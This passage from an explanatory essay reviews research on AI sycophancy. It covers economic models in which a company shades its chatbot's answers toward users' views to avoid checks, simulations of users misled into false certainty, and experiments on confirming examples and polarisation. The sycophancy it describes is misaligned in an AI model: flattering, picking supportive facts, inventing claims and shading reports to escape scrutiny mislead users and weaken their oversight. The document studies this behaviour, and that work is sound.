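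This is the opposite of what Gentzkow and Shapiro found, although in both models a poor source tries to look like a good one. The results differ because the sources give different kinds of answers. When a source can say only yes or no, the better one agrees with the founder more often, because what she believes is probably true. When a source gives a number, the better one typically lands further from her expectation, because its evidence deserves more weight. Suppose the founder expects sales of 1,000 units but thinks they could easily be 200 higher or lower. A source whose evidence deserves 90% of the weight will typically give answers about 190 units from her expectation. If its evidence deserves only 40%, the typical distance is about 126 units, so it has to exaggerate to pass for the better source.

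Sycophancy appears when the founder checks surprising answers more often than expected ones. Even an honest answer from the weaker model tends to be less accurate than one from the advertised model, so checks hurt the company's reputation on average. The company can avoid some of them by moving its answers toward what the founder already thinks.

The trade-off is simplest when the company advertises a nearly perfect model. In that limit, Cheng and Reshidi show, the company does best with the report that minimises

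chance of a check × expected squared error

Suppose the founder checks 20% of the answers that match her expectation, and one percentage point more for every 10 units of difference. The model's evidence deserves 40% of the weight, so its honest estimate has an expected squared error of 24,000, equivalent to a typical error of about 155 units. Moving the report away from that estimate adds the square of the distance:

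| Reported sales | Chance of a check | Expected squared error | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 (honest) | 30% | 24,000 | 7,200 |
| 955 | 24.5% | 27,025 | 6,621 |
| 1,000 (her expectation) | 20% | 34,000 | 6,800 |

The company does best by reporting 955. If the founder checked 30% of answers regardless of the number reported, the company would do best by reporting 900. She got a sycophantic answer because of how she chose which answers to check.

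When the advertised model is good but not nearly perfect, the incentive to look bold remains, and the same model can be sycophantic in some answers and exaggerate in others. In one of Cheng and Reshidi's examples, the model's evidence deserves 30% of the weight and the advertised model's deserves 97%. The user never checks an answer that matches her view, and checks up to 25% of surprising ones. The best policy is then to be sycophantic for about 85% of the model's estimates and to exaggerate the rest, those furthest from her view. With weights of 40% and 90%, their conditions imply that some answers will be sycophantic if she checks expected answers less than about 75% of the time and the rate rises steeply enough with surprise that she checks every very surprising answer.

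In this model, a surprising answer is more likely to have come from the reliable source, so if the founder cared only about estimating sales accurately, she should check surprising answers less often. She has a good reason to check them more often if acting on them is riskier, for instance if her investors will blame her for a mistake only when she departs from the agreed plan. Cheng and Reshidi show that checking surprises more often is the best response when the stakes rise fast enough with the size of the surprise.

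Their model also predicts that sycophancy varies by topic. For a given advertised reliability, sycophancy fades where the AI is nearly as reliable as advertised, because checks reveal little. It also fades where the AI knows almost nothing. Its honest answers there would all be close to the user's view, which would reveal how little it knows, so the company spreads them out. Sycophancy should therefore be most common somewhere between these extremes. A wider gap between advertised and actual reliability can mean more or less sycophancy, depending on why it widened. If advertised reliability rises, sycophancy eventually spreads, but if actual reliability on the topic falls, sycophancy eventually disappears.

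When the advertised reliability is high enough, the model shifts its answers further on topics where its remaining uncertainty is larger relative to the variation in its honest answers. This ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, on a topic where the model's evidence deserves 40% of the weight, and 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, on a topic where it deserves 80%. The comparison assumes that users give equally unusual answers the same scrutiny on both topics.

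If Cheng and Reshidi are right, a company that stopped rewarding agreement in training would still have a reason to make its AI sycophantic. Users also couldn't make the AI honest by checking differently, because no pattern of checking in Cheng and Reshidi's model makes honesty the company's best policy.

### How much evidence supports each route

Training on human approval is the explanation with the most direct support. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that five AI assistants moved toward the views users expressed, and attributed this partly to human judgements that favoured agreeable replies. OpenAI traced a sudden rise in GPT-4o's sycophancy to a change in reward signals, but it had made several changes at once, so it's unclear how much of the rise came from users' ratings. Experiments by Shapira and colleagues also suggest that much of what looks like sycophancy is careless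 learning rather than a wish for approval.

A survey and an experiment also support the first half of Gentzkow and Shapiro's argument, that people think better of sources that agree with them. In the survey, which they cite, nearly 30% of conservatives but under 15% of liberals believed all or most of what Fox News reported. For National Public Radio, the figures were under 20% of conservatives and over 35% of liberals. In the experiment, from 1979, people judged studies of the death penalty to be better done when the results supported their own opinion. People might respond this way because they reason correctly about quality or because they simply like hearing that they are right, and Gentzkow and Shapiro acknowledge that either could explain the experiment's results.

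The evidence that sources respond to being checked is less direct. Gentzkow and Shapiro report that local sports columnists, whose predictions readers can check within days, don't excessively favour the home team. They also report that television news treated the candidates in the 2000 American presidential election more evenly in markets with more competition. Both findings fit the idea that checking restrains slant, but they concern news organisations with large audiences, and an advisor with one client may behave differently.

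Prendergast, Morris, and Che and Kartik show what sensible people would do under certain assumptions, not how often real advisors do it. The two 2026 models of AI are also untested. Cheng and Reshidi point to two findings that sycophancy varies by topic. In one, AI systems adopted a wrong answer from a self-described expert more often on international law than on elementary mathematics. In the other, they were more sycophantic on matters of opinion than on questions with an objective answer. Cheng and Reshidi's model could produce these differences, but so could approval-based training, if raters find it harder to spot wrong answers about law than about arithmetic.

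A sharper test would compare models trained with users who check surprising answers to those trained with users who check at random. Cheng and Reshidi's account predicts more sycophancy in the first set of models, even if neither group of users rewards agreement. Hörner and Onuchic suggest varying what users are told about a chatbot's reputation and seeing whether its mistakes move toward the answers users already expected.

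## What happens when listeners take agreement for evidence

If the founder believes her advisor is impartial when the advisor only repeats her view, each "I agree" makes her more confident, and these increases add up over a long conversation.

### Examples that fit the listener's guess

Batista and Griffiths, in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a user who tells a chatbot her best guess and asks for more evidence. An unbiased chatbot would draw its examples from the real world, but a sycophantic one offers examples that would be typical if her guess were right. The user doesn't know this, so she revises her beliefs as if the examples came from the real world.

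Suppose a hundred founders each give their product a 70% chance of covering its costs. Each states a guess to the chatbot and asks for a comment from a trial customer. Batista and Griffiths assume that people state guesses in proportion to their confidence, so 70 founders say that the product will cover its costs and 30 say that it won't. Suppose also that 60% of customers praise a good product and 40% praise a bad one, and that the chatbot supplies whichever mix fits the guess. The first comment is then praise with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. Praise raises a founder's confidence to 78% and criticism lowers it to 61%, so the average afterwards is

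0.54 × 78% + 0.46 × 61% = 70%

The founders as a group have made no progress, whether their products are good or bad. Genuine comments would have moved the average to 71% if the products were good and to 68% if they were bad. Batista and Griffiths prove the general result in a few lines. Write d for an example and h for a hypothesis. Because the users' guesses follow their prior, the chance of seeing d is the same P(d) that appears in the denominator of Bayes' rule, and it cancels:

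Σ P(d) × P(h | d) = Σ P(d | h) × P(h) = P(h)

After 50 comments, a founder who guessed that her product would succeed, and kept to that guess, has typically heard 30 favourable comments and 20 unfavourable ones. That multiplies her odds by (3/2)¹⁰, or about 58, and raises her confidence in success to 99%. A founder who guessed failure has typically heard the reverse and ends at 4%. Genuine comments would have brought both founders near 99% if the product was good and near 4% if it was bad. Neither founder has any reason to suspect the chatbot, because she hears exactly the mix of comments she would expect if her guess were right.

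Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people, using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Each participant saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind it. She stated a guess, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct, and then received another sequence from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, for three rounds in all. The rule was only that all three numbers must be even, but people tend to start with something narrower, such as "even numbers increasing by 2". The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences:

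| Sequences the chatbot offered | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Even numbers that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Even numbers that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Its own choice, with no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to praise the participant's thinking but none about sequences, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. Flattery therefore did no more harm than the default chatbot's behaviour, which suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than the tone.

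The sequences that fitted a participant's guess also obeyed the true rule, so they were misleading only because of how the chatbot selected them. Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 100. There are 125,000 sequences of three even numbers, counting repeats, and only 48 of them increase by 2 each time. If the chatbot picked at random from the sequences that obeyed whichever rule was true, the chance of seeing 8-10-12 would be 1 in 48 under the participant's narrow rule and 1 in 125,000 under the true one. A participant who believed the chatbot picked this way should treat 8-10-12 as evidence of about 2,600 to 1 for her narrow rule. But if the chatbot picks only sequences that fit her guess, 8-10-12 is equally likely under both rules, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the sequence is not evidence for either rule.

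Random sequences also worked better than contradiction. A chatbot contradicting the guess "increasing by 2" might offer 2-8-14, but the participant can then switch to "increasing by equal steps". A random sequence such as 18-4-10 refutes both guesses, along with many others she hasn't thought of. Because the contradicting chatbot chose its examples based on her guess, they gave her information mainly about that guess.

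The difference between the contradicting and confirming chatbots in how many people found the rule could easily be chance (p = 0.14), although the difference in confidence could not. The advantage of random sequences over the default chatbot is much more certain, at 23.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13 to 34). But 16.1% of the people who saw random sequences gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming ones. If people who were stuck tended to leave, the 29.5% discovery rate for random sequences is too high. If the same 16% were missing from the count of discoveries and none of them would have found the rule, the rate would be about 25%, still four times the default chatbot's.

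The dropout may also help explain why people keep listening to unhelpful advisors. Random sequences left people less sure of themselves, and more of them quit. But the task was an abstract puzzle that took a median of 5.4 minutes and paid $1.10, and people may respond differently on subjects they care about.

### A hundred rounds with a sycophantic chatbot

In early 2025 an accountant named Eugene Torres began using a chatbot for office work, and within weeks he believed that he was living in a false universe. Chandra and colleagues cite his case and almost 300 others collected by the Human Line Project, in which long conversations with chatbots left people convinced of outlandish things. To see whether sycophancy alone could produce this, they simulated a user who makes no errors of reasoning. Each round of conversation has four steps:

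1. The user voices an opinion for or against H, with probabilities that match her current belief.
2. The chatbot privately observes two facts. Each supports the truth with probability 3/5 and the false view with probability 2/5.
3. With probability α, the pleasing rate, the chatbot makes whatever claim about a fact will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
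4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The user starts at 50% confidence, and each conversation lasts 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each of eleven pleasing rates, from 0 to 1, and counted those in which the user ever reached 99% confidence in the false view.

The naive user takes every reply for an honest report of a random fact, so she gives each one a likelihood ratio of 3/2. She becomes 99% confident in the false view once she has heard 12 more replies for it than against it. This almost never happens with an impartial chatbot, but it happens significantly more often at every pleasing rate α from 0.1 upward. At α = 1, the chatbot supports whatever she says regardless of the facts, and she reaches 99% in the false view in half of all conversations. If she voices the false view first, the chatbot's support makes her a little more likely to voice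 it again, and the chatbot then supports her again. At α = 0.5, her chance of reaching 99% in the false view is about 31% in a conversation with no time limit.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invents claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion, to check that the damage came from sycophancy and not just from invented facts. At every pleasing rate above 0, this chatbot misled naive users less often than the sycophantic one did, because its errors did not build on the users' earlier ones.

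The naive user calculates correctly, but she assigns zero probability to the chatbot being sycophantic, and no evidence can change a probability of zero. An impartial chatbot would support her opinion twelve times in a row at most about once in 460 attempts, so anyone who had allowed even a small chance of sycophancy would begin to suspect it after such a run. She is "ideal" only in how she reasons from her assumptions, one of which is false.

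### Misleading with true facts

In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, stopping a chatbot from inventing things only partly protected naive users. Their factual chatbot could report only what it had observed, but it still picked the fact that suited the user. Naive users did better with it than with the chatbot that invented claims, but even at α = 0.1 they reached 99% confidence in the false view significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot.

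The reason lies in how often the chatbot can find a suitable fact. Suppose the user voices the false view. Any one fact supports it only 40% of the time, and she expects to hear support at that rate if she is wrong. But the chatbot has two facts to choose from, and at least one of them supports her with probability

1 − 0.6² = 0.64

With five facts, the figure would be 92%. She hears true facts that support her view most of the time and concludes that she is right. With two facts, a user who keeps voicing the false view hears more support than opposition once the pleasing rate passes about 0.42. Below that rate, she still tends to move back toward the truth, but more slowly than she would with an impartial chatbot, so a run of bad luck is more likely to bring her to 99% confidence in the false view.

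A listener who knows how the chatbot selects facts can still learn from them, as she could from the advisor who sided with her unless both of his checks went against her. If the chatbot always looks for a supportive fact, it finds one with probability 0.84 if she is right and 0.64 if she is wrong. A supportive fact therefore shifts the odds by 1.3 to 1 in her favour, and an unwelcome one shifts them by 2.25 to 1 against her. So a chatbot limited to facts is useful even at α = 1, whereas one that could invent evidence would give her no information.

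### How often an ideal listener can be misled

False certainty was much rarer in the simulations of informed users, who start by treating every pleasing rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely and update their estimate as they go. It was still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot at pleasing rates from 0.1 to 0.5, but it declined from 0.6 upward because these users soon detect a chatbot that almost always agrees. When the chatbot could report only true facts, the excess over the impartial chatbot began at a pleasing rate of 0.2 and kept growing as the rate rose. Chandra and colleagues suspect that a biased selection of true facts is harder to detect than made-up claims.

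They conclude that even an ideal reasoner who fully knows the chatbot's strategy is vulnerable. Probability theory, however, sets a low limit on how vulnerable she can be.

Consider the odds that the informed user gives the false view against the true one. They start at 1 to 1. Each reply r multiplies them by its probability under the false view divided by its probability under the true view. The true view is in fact correct, so the average of her new odds is

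old odds × Σ P(r | true view) × [P(r | false view) / P(r | true view)] = old odds × Σ P(r | false view) = old odds

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible replies under the false view add up to 1. Her odds for the false view may rise or fall in any one conversation, but on average they stay at 1. A quantity that behaves this way is called a martingale, and *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) proves the same property for the odds that a statistician computes as data arrive.

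Suppose she stops each conversation as soon as she reaches 99% confidence in the false view, where her odds are at least 99 to 1. She can get there in at most 1 in 99 conversations, or about 1%, because a larger share would by itself push her average odds above 1, which is impossible. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces to Jean Ville's work of 1939 and describes as "quite tight" in practice. For instance, with a chatbot that she knows to be impartial, the chance of ever hearing 12 more misleading replies than accurate ones is (2/3)¹², or 1 in 130. This is slightly below the limit of 1 in 99 because the reply that brings the lead to 12 takes her odds past 99 to 1, to 130 to 1.

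The limit depends on how confident she is at the start. *Derivation of Kerridge's law* (Fowlie, 2021) gives a version for unequal priors, in which the 1/99 is multiplied by the prior odds for the false view. A founder who starts 70% confident in a bad product would reach 99% confidence in at most 7/3 × 1/99, or 2.4%, of cases. This limit holds even if she plans to keep asking until the chatbot convinces her, so she will usually never reach 99%, however long she asks.

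The 1% figure holds only if she correctly understands how the chatbot chooses its replies. It is an average over the pleasing rates she considered possible, weighted by how likely she thought each one was, so she might be misled more often at one rate if she is misled less often at others. The simulations are consistent with this. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the vertical axis of the chart for informed users runs only to 1.5%, while the one for naive users runs to 60%.

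Chandra and colleagues compare their result to Bayesian persuasion, a theory in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor selects evidence. The same limit applies to the prosecutor. Suppose half of all defendants are guilty and the judge convicts only when at least 99% sure of guilt. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and one in 99 innocent defendants. The judge is then correctly 99% sure that each incriminated defendant is guilty. If the investigation incriminated any more innocent people, the judge would stop convicting.

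A single piece of evidence can often mislead a careful reasoner. In *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, Francetich and Kreps (2014) imagine that Alice thinks a die is 10% likely to be loaded. A loaded die would land on five with probability 1/5 instead of 1/6. If the die is loaded, there is an 80% chance that her first throw will show another number and lower her confidence that it is loaded to 9.64%. A five would raise her confidence to 11.76%, so her average confidence after one throw of a loaded die is 10.06%. Francetich and Kreps prove that if a reasoner's model is correct, their average confidence in the truth never falls below its starting level. A sycophantic chatbot can therefore slow or stop an informed user's progress toward the truth, but it cannot reverse that progress on average.

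An informed user who acts on 99% confidence has to accept an occasional mistake from any source, even an impartial one. The naive user at α = 1 almost always becomes 99% sure of something, but she is wrong half the time. The chatbot's policy misleads her systematically, and she could avoid this only by giving up her belief that the chatbot is impartial.

The small excess among informed users still matters if enough people use chatbots. Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people." But their simulations give much more reason to worry about users who misjudge the source than about users who understand it correctly and reason well.

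Most real users probably fall between the two. Allan Brooks believed he had made a mathematical discovery. Both he and Torres came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but they carried on. In studies reviewed by Chandra and colleagues, some people who noticed sycophancy became sceptical, while others accepted or even liked it. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on 30 decisions, people with opposite leanings moved closer together after sycophantic advice, which would be surprising if they had all been naive.

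### Judging a source by one's own opinions

A listener who never finds out whether her advisor was right can compare his verdicts only with her own judgement.

Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, analyse a listener who takes agreement for evidence. On each of a long series of questions, she works out her own answer and hears a report from a source, but she never learns the correct answer. She knows that her own reasoning is often wrong, but she is certain that it is unbiased. So if a source's reports tend to match her conclusions, she infers that the source is accurate.

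Suppose the founder slightly favours selling online over selling through shops. Some consultants share this preference and others have the opposite one, and none of them hears her opinion before reporting. Gentzkow and colleagues measure accuracy as the correlation of a person's answers with the truth, and bias as their correlation with the answer that suits one side, once the truth is allowed for. The match between the founder and a consultant is then

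(her accuracy × his accuracy) + (her bias × his bias)

She believes that her own bias is zero, so she puts the whole match down to accuracy and divides it by her own accuracy to estimate his. Her trust in him, which is her estimate of his accuracy, is therefore

his accuracy + (her bias × his bias) / her accuracy

If her accuracy is 0.2 and her bias is 0.1, this gives:

| Consultant | Accuracy | Bias toward online sales | The founder's trust |
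|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Shares her preference | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Has the opposite preference | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.1 |

The listener trusts the consultant who shares her preference more than the neutral one, who is better informed. The like-minded consultant is only as accurate as the third, but she thinks he is excellent and the third is nearly useless. Her own bias is small, but it has a large effect on her judgment because she divides by her accuracy, which is also small. Her reasoning has a correlation of 0.12 with the neutral consultant's reports and 0.14 with the like-minded consultant's, and this slight difference leads her to trust the wrong one. If her bias were as large as her accuracy, she would think a consultant who always gave the pro-online answer was perfect, even if his reports had no connection with the truth.

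In an extension of the model, the listener also knows which answer suits each side and is unsure how accurate her own reasoning is. She may then become overconfident, but never underconfident. If a source agrees with her more closely than she thought possible, she can only conclude that she is a better judge than she believed. Consulting a wide range of sources may not help, because she compares them all with the same biased judgement.

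Someone who repeats the founder's opinions back to her would do best by this standard, because his answers would always match hers. If she thought he had reached his answers independently, she would have to conclude that they were both always right.

Experiments with chatbots offer some evidence that people trust sources that agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model as more capable and more principled, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with four personas. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer on factual questions, the persona told to put accuracy before agreement was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary persona and 8.7% for the most sycophantic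 one. Yet the 200 people who discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with these personas rated the accurate one as less trustworthy than the ordinary one.

People had little chance to notice that the accurate version was accurate, because policy questions of this kind have no agreed answers to check. They may also have objected to its manner, since they found it less respectful. Trust did not simply rise with agreement, because people trusted the two sycophantic versions no more than the ordinary one. The ordinary version already sided with users 71.7% of the time on a test of opinions about language research, so further agreement may have added little. The four groups changed their opinions about equally often, but compared with people who talked to the ordinary version, those who talked to the accurate one were more likely to finish less confident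 than they began.

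## How much leaning a listener can correct for

How much a client can learn from an advisor who leans toward what she hopes to hear depends on what form the lean takes and what she knows about it. If a sycophantic advisor adds 100 units to every sales forecast he gives her, and she knows this, she can subtract them. She goes wrong only if she is mistaken about him, like the rational user in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, who assumes a sycophantic chatbot is impartial.

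### Subtracting a lean

Conlon and Schwardmann model an AI assistant that trades off accuracy against pleasing the user. It has evidence about a number, such as a product's monthly sales, in the form of a signal s, which is the true figure plus a random error. It also knows the user's leaning d, which is +1 if she leans toward a high figure and −1 if she leans toward a low one. It sends the message m that maximises

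−(m − s)² + 2βdm

Here (m − s)² is the penalty for departing from the signal, and 2βdm is the reward for moving in the user's direction. Setting the derivative to zero gives

m = s + βd

so the assistant reports its signal plus a lean of β toward the user.

The user can't see β, but she expects it to be about β̄, with variance σ_β². She removes a lean of β̄ from the message and averages what remains with her own expectation μ. Her new estimate is (1 − w)μ + w(m − β̄d), and the weight she gives the advice is

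w = σ_u² / (σ_u² + σ_a² + σ_β²)

where σ_u² is the variance of her prior and σ_a² the variance of the assistant's error. If two users lean in opposite directions and their expectations are Δμ apart, the advice changes the gap between them by

w × [2(β − β̄) − Δμ]

on average. The 2 appears because any lean they fail to remove pushes one of them up and the other down.

Suppose the founder expects to sell 1,200 units a month and her business partner expects 800. In hundreds of units above or below 1,000, they start at +2 and −2, a gap of 4. Their expectations and the advisor's research all have a variance of 1, which means that each is typically off by 100 units. If the research points to 1,000, they end up as follows:

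| What both listeners know about the lean | Weight on the advice | Founder | Partner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No advice) | – | +2 | −2 | 4 |
| Its exact size | 1/2 | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| Its average size, with a variance of 2 | 1/4 | +1.5 | −1.5 | 3 |
| They think it is 1 smaller than it is | 1/2 | +1.5 | −1.5 | 3 |
| They think it is 3 smaller than it is | 1/2 | +2.5 | −2.5 | 5 |

Listeners who know the size of the advisor's lean can subtract it and lose no information, whether he adds 50 units or 500. If they are unsure of its size, they sensibly give his advice less weight and learn less from it. If they underestimate it, they mistake the part they don't subtract for a research finding in their own favour. His advice drives them further apart only if they underestimate the lean by more than half the original gap, which here is 200 units.

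In the third and fourth rows of the table, the founder reaches the same estimate but with different confidence. If her prior is sound, her expected squared error is 1 without advice and 0.5 when she knows the lean exactly. It is 0.75 both when she is unsure of the lean and when she underestimates it by 1. The unsure founder knows this, but the one who underestimates the lean believes her error is 0.5, so she may act when she should have kept looking.

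A listener can also subtract a known lean only if the scale has room for the advisor to shift every answer by that amount. Suppose an advisor takes 300 units off every sales forecast to suit a pessimistic client. He can't do this when his research points to 200, because sales can't be negative. If he reports zero for every figure below 300, she can't tell those figures apart. A yes-or-no verdict leaves no room for this correction, because a "no" that the advisor has changed to "yes" sounds the same as a "yes" that his research supports.

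### Learning the size of a lean

A listener may do better with a less expert advisor whom she understands. Sethi and Yildiz (2016), in *Communication with Unknown Perspectives*, study people who must weigh how well informed a source is against how well they understand it when choosing whose opinion to hear. The founder learns more from a consultant whose research has an error variance of 2 and whose lean she knows than from one whose research has an error variance of 1 but whose lean has a variance of 2. The total noise is 2 with the first consultant and 3 with the second.

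*Truth and Deception* (2026) builds on a model that Fischer and Verrecchia published in 2000, in which a sender gains from a higher market price, but only he knows how much. The less certain readers are about how much he gains, the less his report changes their beliefs.

Readers become less unsure of an advisor's leaning as they gain experience with her. Lukyanov and Pototskiy (2026), in *The Price of a Familiar Perspective*, describe an investor who has followed an analyst for years and knows how her standing outlook colours her reports. In their model, each report blends that outlook with new evidence in known proportions, so a reader who knows the outlook can recover the evidence exactly. Suppose the evidence is as noisy as the reader's own prior, and the reader is initially just as unsure of the analyst's outlook. By their formulas, one report then cuts expected squared error by 33% for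 a newcomer, 40% for someone who has read two earlier reports, 46% for someone who has read ten, and 50% for someone who knows the outlook perfectly.

The reader can learn this much without finding out whether the analyst was right, because she knows the average true value and can see that the reports tend to be higher. If she also learns the true outcomes, the figure after two earlier reports is 43% instead of 40%.

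Lukyanov and Pototskiy's analyst has the same outlook whoever is reading, but a sycophant's lean changes direction with the client. The founder therefore can't measure it by checking whether his reports run high on average. Comparing the forecasts he gives when she is hopeful with those he gives when she is doubtful isn't enough either, because her hopes may be well founded.

Asking an AI assistant twice, with opposite leanings, also measures how far it leans. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, the replies would be s + β and s − β, where s is what the assistant's evidence points to and β is its lean. The average of the replies is s, and half the difference between them is β. If the assistant says 1,150 when she sounds hopeful and 850 when she sounds doubtful, its evidence points to 1,000 and its lean is 150. She doesn't need to know the lean beforehand, as long as the assistant has the same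 evidence and leans equally far both times.

### Blending in the listener's view

An advisor might also accommodate a client by averaging his findings with her view. Take an invented policy, which is not part of Conlon and Schwardmann's model: he gives her view a share c and his signal the rest, and reports

m = (1 − c)s + cμ + imprecision

The imprecision, with a variance of 0.25, stands for rounding, vague wording and anything else that keeps his report from being exact. A listener who knows c and her own view μ can subtract cμ and divide by 1 − c. This gives her back his signal, but it also magnifies the imprecision. If the signal's own error has a variance of 1, the total noise is

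1 + 0.25 / (1 − c)²

and for the founder and her partner, who start 4 apart, it has these effects:

| Share of the listener's view, c | Noise in what she recovers | Weight on the advice | Advice narrows the gap by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 44% | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 33% | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 26 | 4% | 0.15 |
| 1 | Nothing to recover | 0% | 0 |

An advisor who shifts the report halfway toward the founder's expectation loses a moderate amount of information, but one who shifts it nine tenths of the way loses almost all of it. When c is 0.9 and the founder expects 1,200 units, research pointing to 800 produces a report of about 1,160, and research pointing to 1,000 produces one of about 1,180. The 200-unit difference in the evidence shrinks to 20 units in the report, which is less than the typical imprecision of 50. If the lean were a fixed, known amount, the noise would stay at 1.25 however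 large the lean was.

The listener must also know how much weight the advisor gives her view. Suppose the advisor's research points to 800, and he averages it with the founder's 1,200 and reports 1,000. If she knows he averages the two, she works back to 800 and settles on about 1,067, but if she takes 1,000 for his own finding, she settles on about 1,111.

The listener also loses this information if the advisor blends her view into his advice because he honestly thinks it deserves some weight. This is another reason for him to state his own finding separately.

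### Objecting only to strong evidence

On a yes-or-no question, an advisor can accommodate a client by keeping small doubts to himself. The advisor with two checks, who sided with the founder unless both went against her, behaved like this. Another invented example, with evidence of different strengths, shows when such a policy can help her. Suppose the advisor's research comes out in one of four ways, with these probabilities:

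| Result of the research | If the product will cover its costs | If it will not |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly favourable | 45% | 5% |
| Weakly favourable | 30% | 20% |
| Weakly unfavourable | 20% | 30% |
| Strongly unfavourable | 5% | 45% |

If the advisor plainly reports which side the research favours, he backs 75% of good products and 25% of bad ones, so his verdict shifts the odds by a factor of 3 in either direction. If he objects only when the research is strongly unfavourable, he objects to 45% of bad products and 5% of good ones. His objection then shifts the odds against the product by a factor of 9 (45/5), while his agreement shifts them in its favour by a factor of about 1.7 (95/55).

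If a founder starts out 70% confident, her confidence rises to 80% when the accommodating advisor agrees and falls to 21% when he objects. With the plain advisor, it would rise to 88% or fall to 44%. On average, each advisor gives her about 0.16 bits of information.

The accommodating advisor is nevertheless more useful to her. With $100,000 to gain or lose, she expects $40,000 from launching without advice, $45,000 from following the plain advisor and $50,000 from following the accommodating one. Weakly unfavourable research would still leave her 61% confident, so she should launch, but the plain advisor gives the same "no" to weakly and strongly unfavourable research. The accommodating advisor says "no" only when the research is bad enough that she should not launch.

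The advantage depends on her prior. If she thought the chances were even but had told both advisors she was hopeful, she would expect $25,000 with the plain advisor and $20,000 with the accommodating one, because weak evidence should then be enough to determine her decision.

Correcting for the advisor's leaning also depends on the listener knowing his policy. If she mistakes the accommodating advisor for a plain one, his agreement will make her 88% confident when she should be 80% confident.

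### Thirty decisions with a sycophantic chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann developed their model to explain an experiment in which sycophantic advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together. In March 2026, they recruited about 1,500 American adults online and gave each of them ten decisions, picked at random from 30. They took all 30 from an earlier study by other economists to avoid choosing decisions that suited their hypothesis. The decisions included dividing $1,000 between savings and shares, choosing how much of $3 to give a stranger, working out a tax bill, forecasting a company's earnings and rating a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. Most could affect what the participants or other people were paid.

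Participants first said which way they were leaning. They made about a third of their decisions without any advice, and the rest after discussing the decision for about three minutes with a chatbot that ran on either GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. When they decided without a chat, people with opposite leanings made choices that differed by 1.03 standard deviations, which shows how far apart they would have been anyway.

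The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, and it gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. Yet the two sides ended 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat, about a fifth of the gap, and each side moved about equally far. The estimates point toward convergence in 25 of the 30 decisions. Only the decision about how much to pay for coffee showed even marginally significant evidence of divergence.

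For another third of the decisions, the researchers added an instruction to help the user feel confident in her leaning. The table compares the two versions, with all changes in standard deviations relative to no chat:

| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of arguments that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the gap between the two sides' choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
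| Change in the gap between their confidence in their leanings | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Change in error, on 7 decisions with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Change in certainty about the choice, on the other 23 | +0.13 | +0.20 |

The extra sycophancy removed nearly all of the convergence. On average, people who talked to the more sycophantic version chose much as they would have with no advice, but they were more confident that their leanings were right.

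Of the chatbot's three measured traits, the share of supporting arguments best predicted how far apart users ended up, followed by agreement and then flattery. Extra supporting arguments showed no sign of making users more receptive to opposing ones.

Most researchers surveyed did not expect these results either. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to suppose that the chatbot was sycophantic. 82% predicted that it would push people apart, and only 10% expected convergence as large as the experiment found (0.13 on the slightly different measure used for this comparison). The survey had just asked about sycophancy, which may have encouraged the experts to expect harm.

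Most of the experts who predicted convergence expected more sycophancy to bring people even closer together. The more sycophantic version had the opposite effect. Only 2.4% of the experts predicted both that the ordinary chatbot would bring people together and that sycophancy would counteract this.

### Did the users correct for the lean?

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expected the ordinary chatbot to be sycophantic and allowed for it. If users were exactly right about its lean, the paper's model implies that they gave its advice a weight of 0.22/1.03, or about 21%. The more sycophantic version must then have leaned about 0.44 standard deviations further than users expected. If it had leaned 0.51 standard deviations further than expected, which is half the original gap, the convergence would have disappeared.

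But users could have converged just as much while correcting for only part of the lean. If they gave the advice a weight of 30%, for example, they could have underestimated the ordinary chatbot's lean by 0.15 standard deviations and still ended 0.22 closer together. The experiment didn't measure how much weight users gave the advice or what lean they expected, so we can't tell which case occurred.

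Conlon and Schwardmann's best evidence that listeners correct for leaning is that experienced users converged more. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people who used AI tools at least weekly ended 0.26 standard deviations closer together, compared with 0.10 for everyone else. Regular users may have learned how far chatbots lean.

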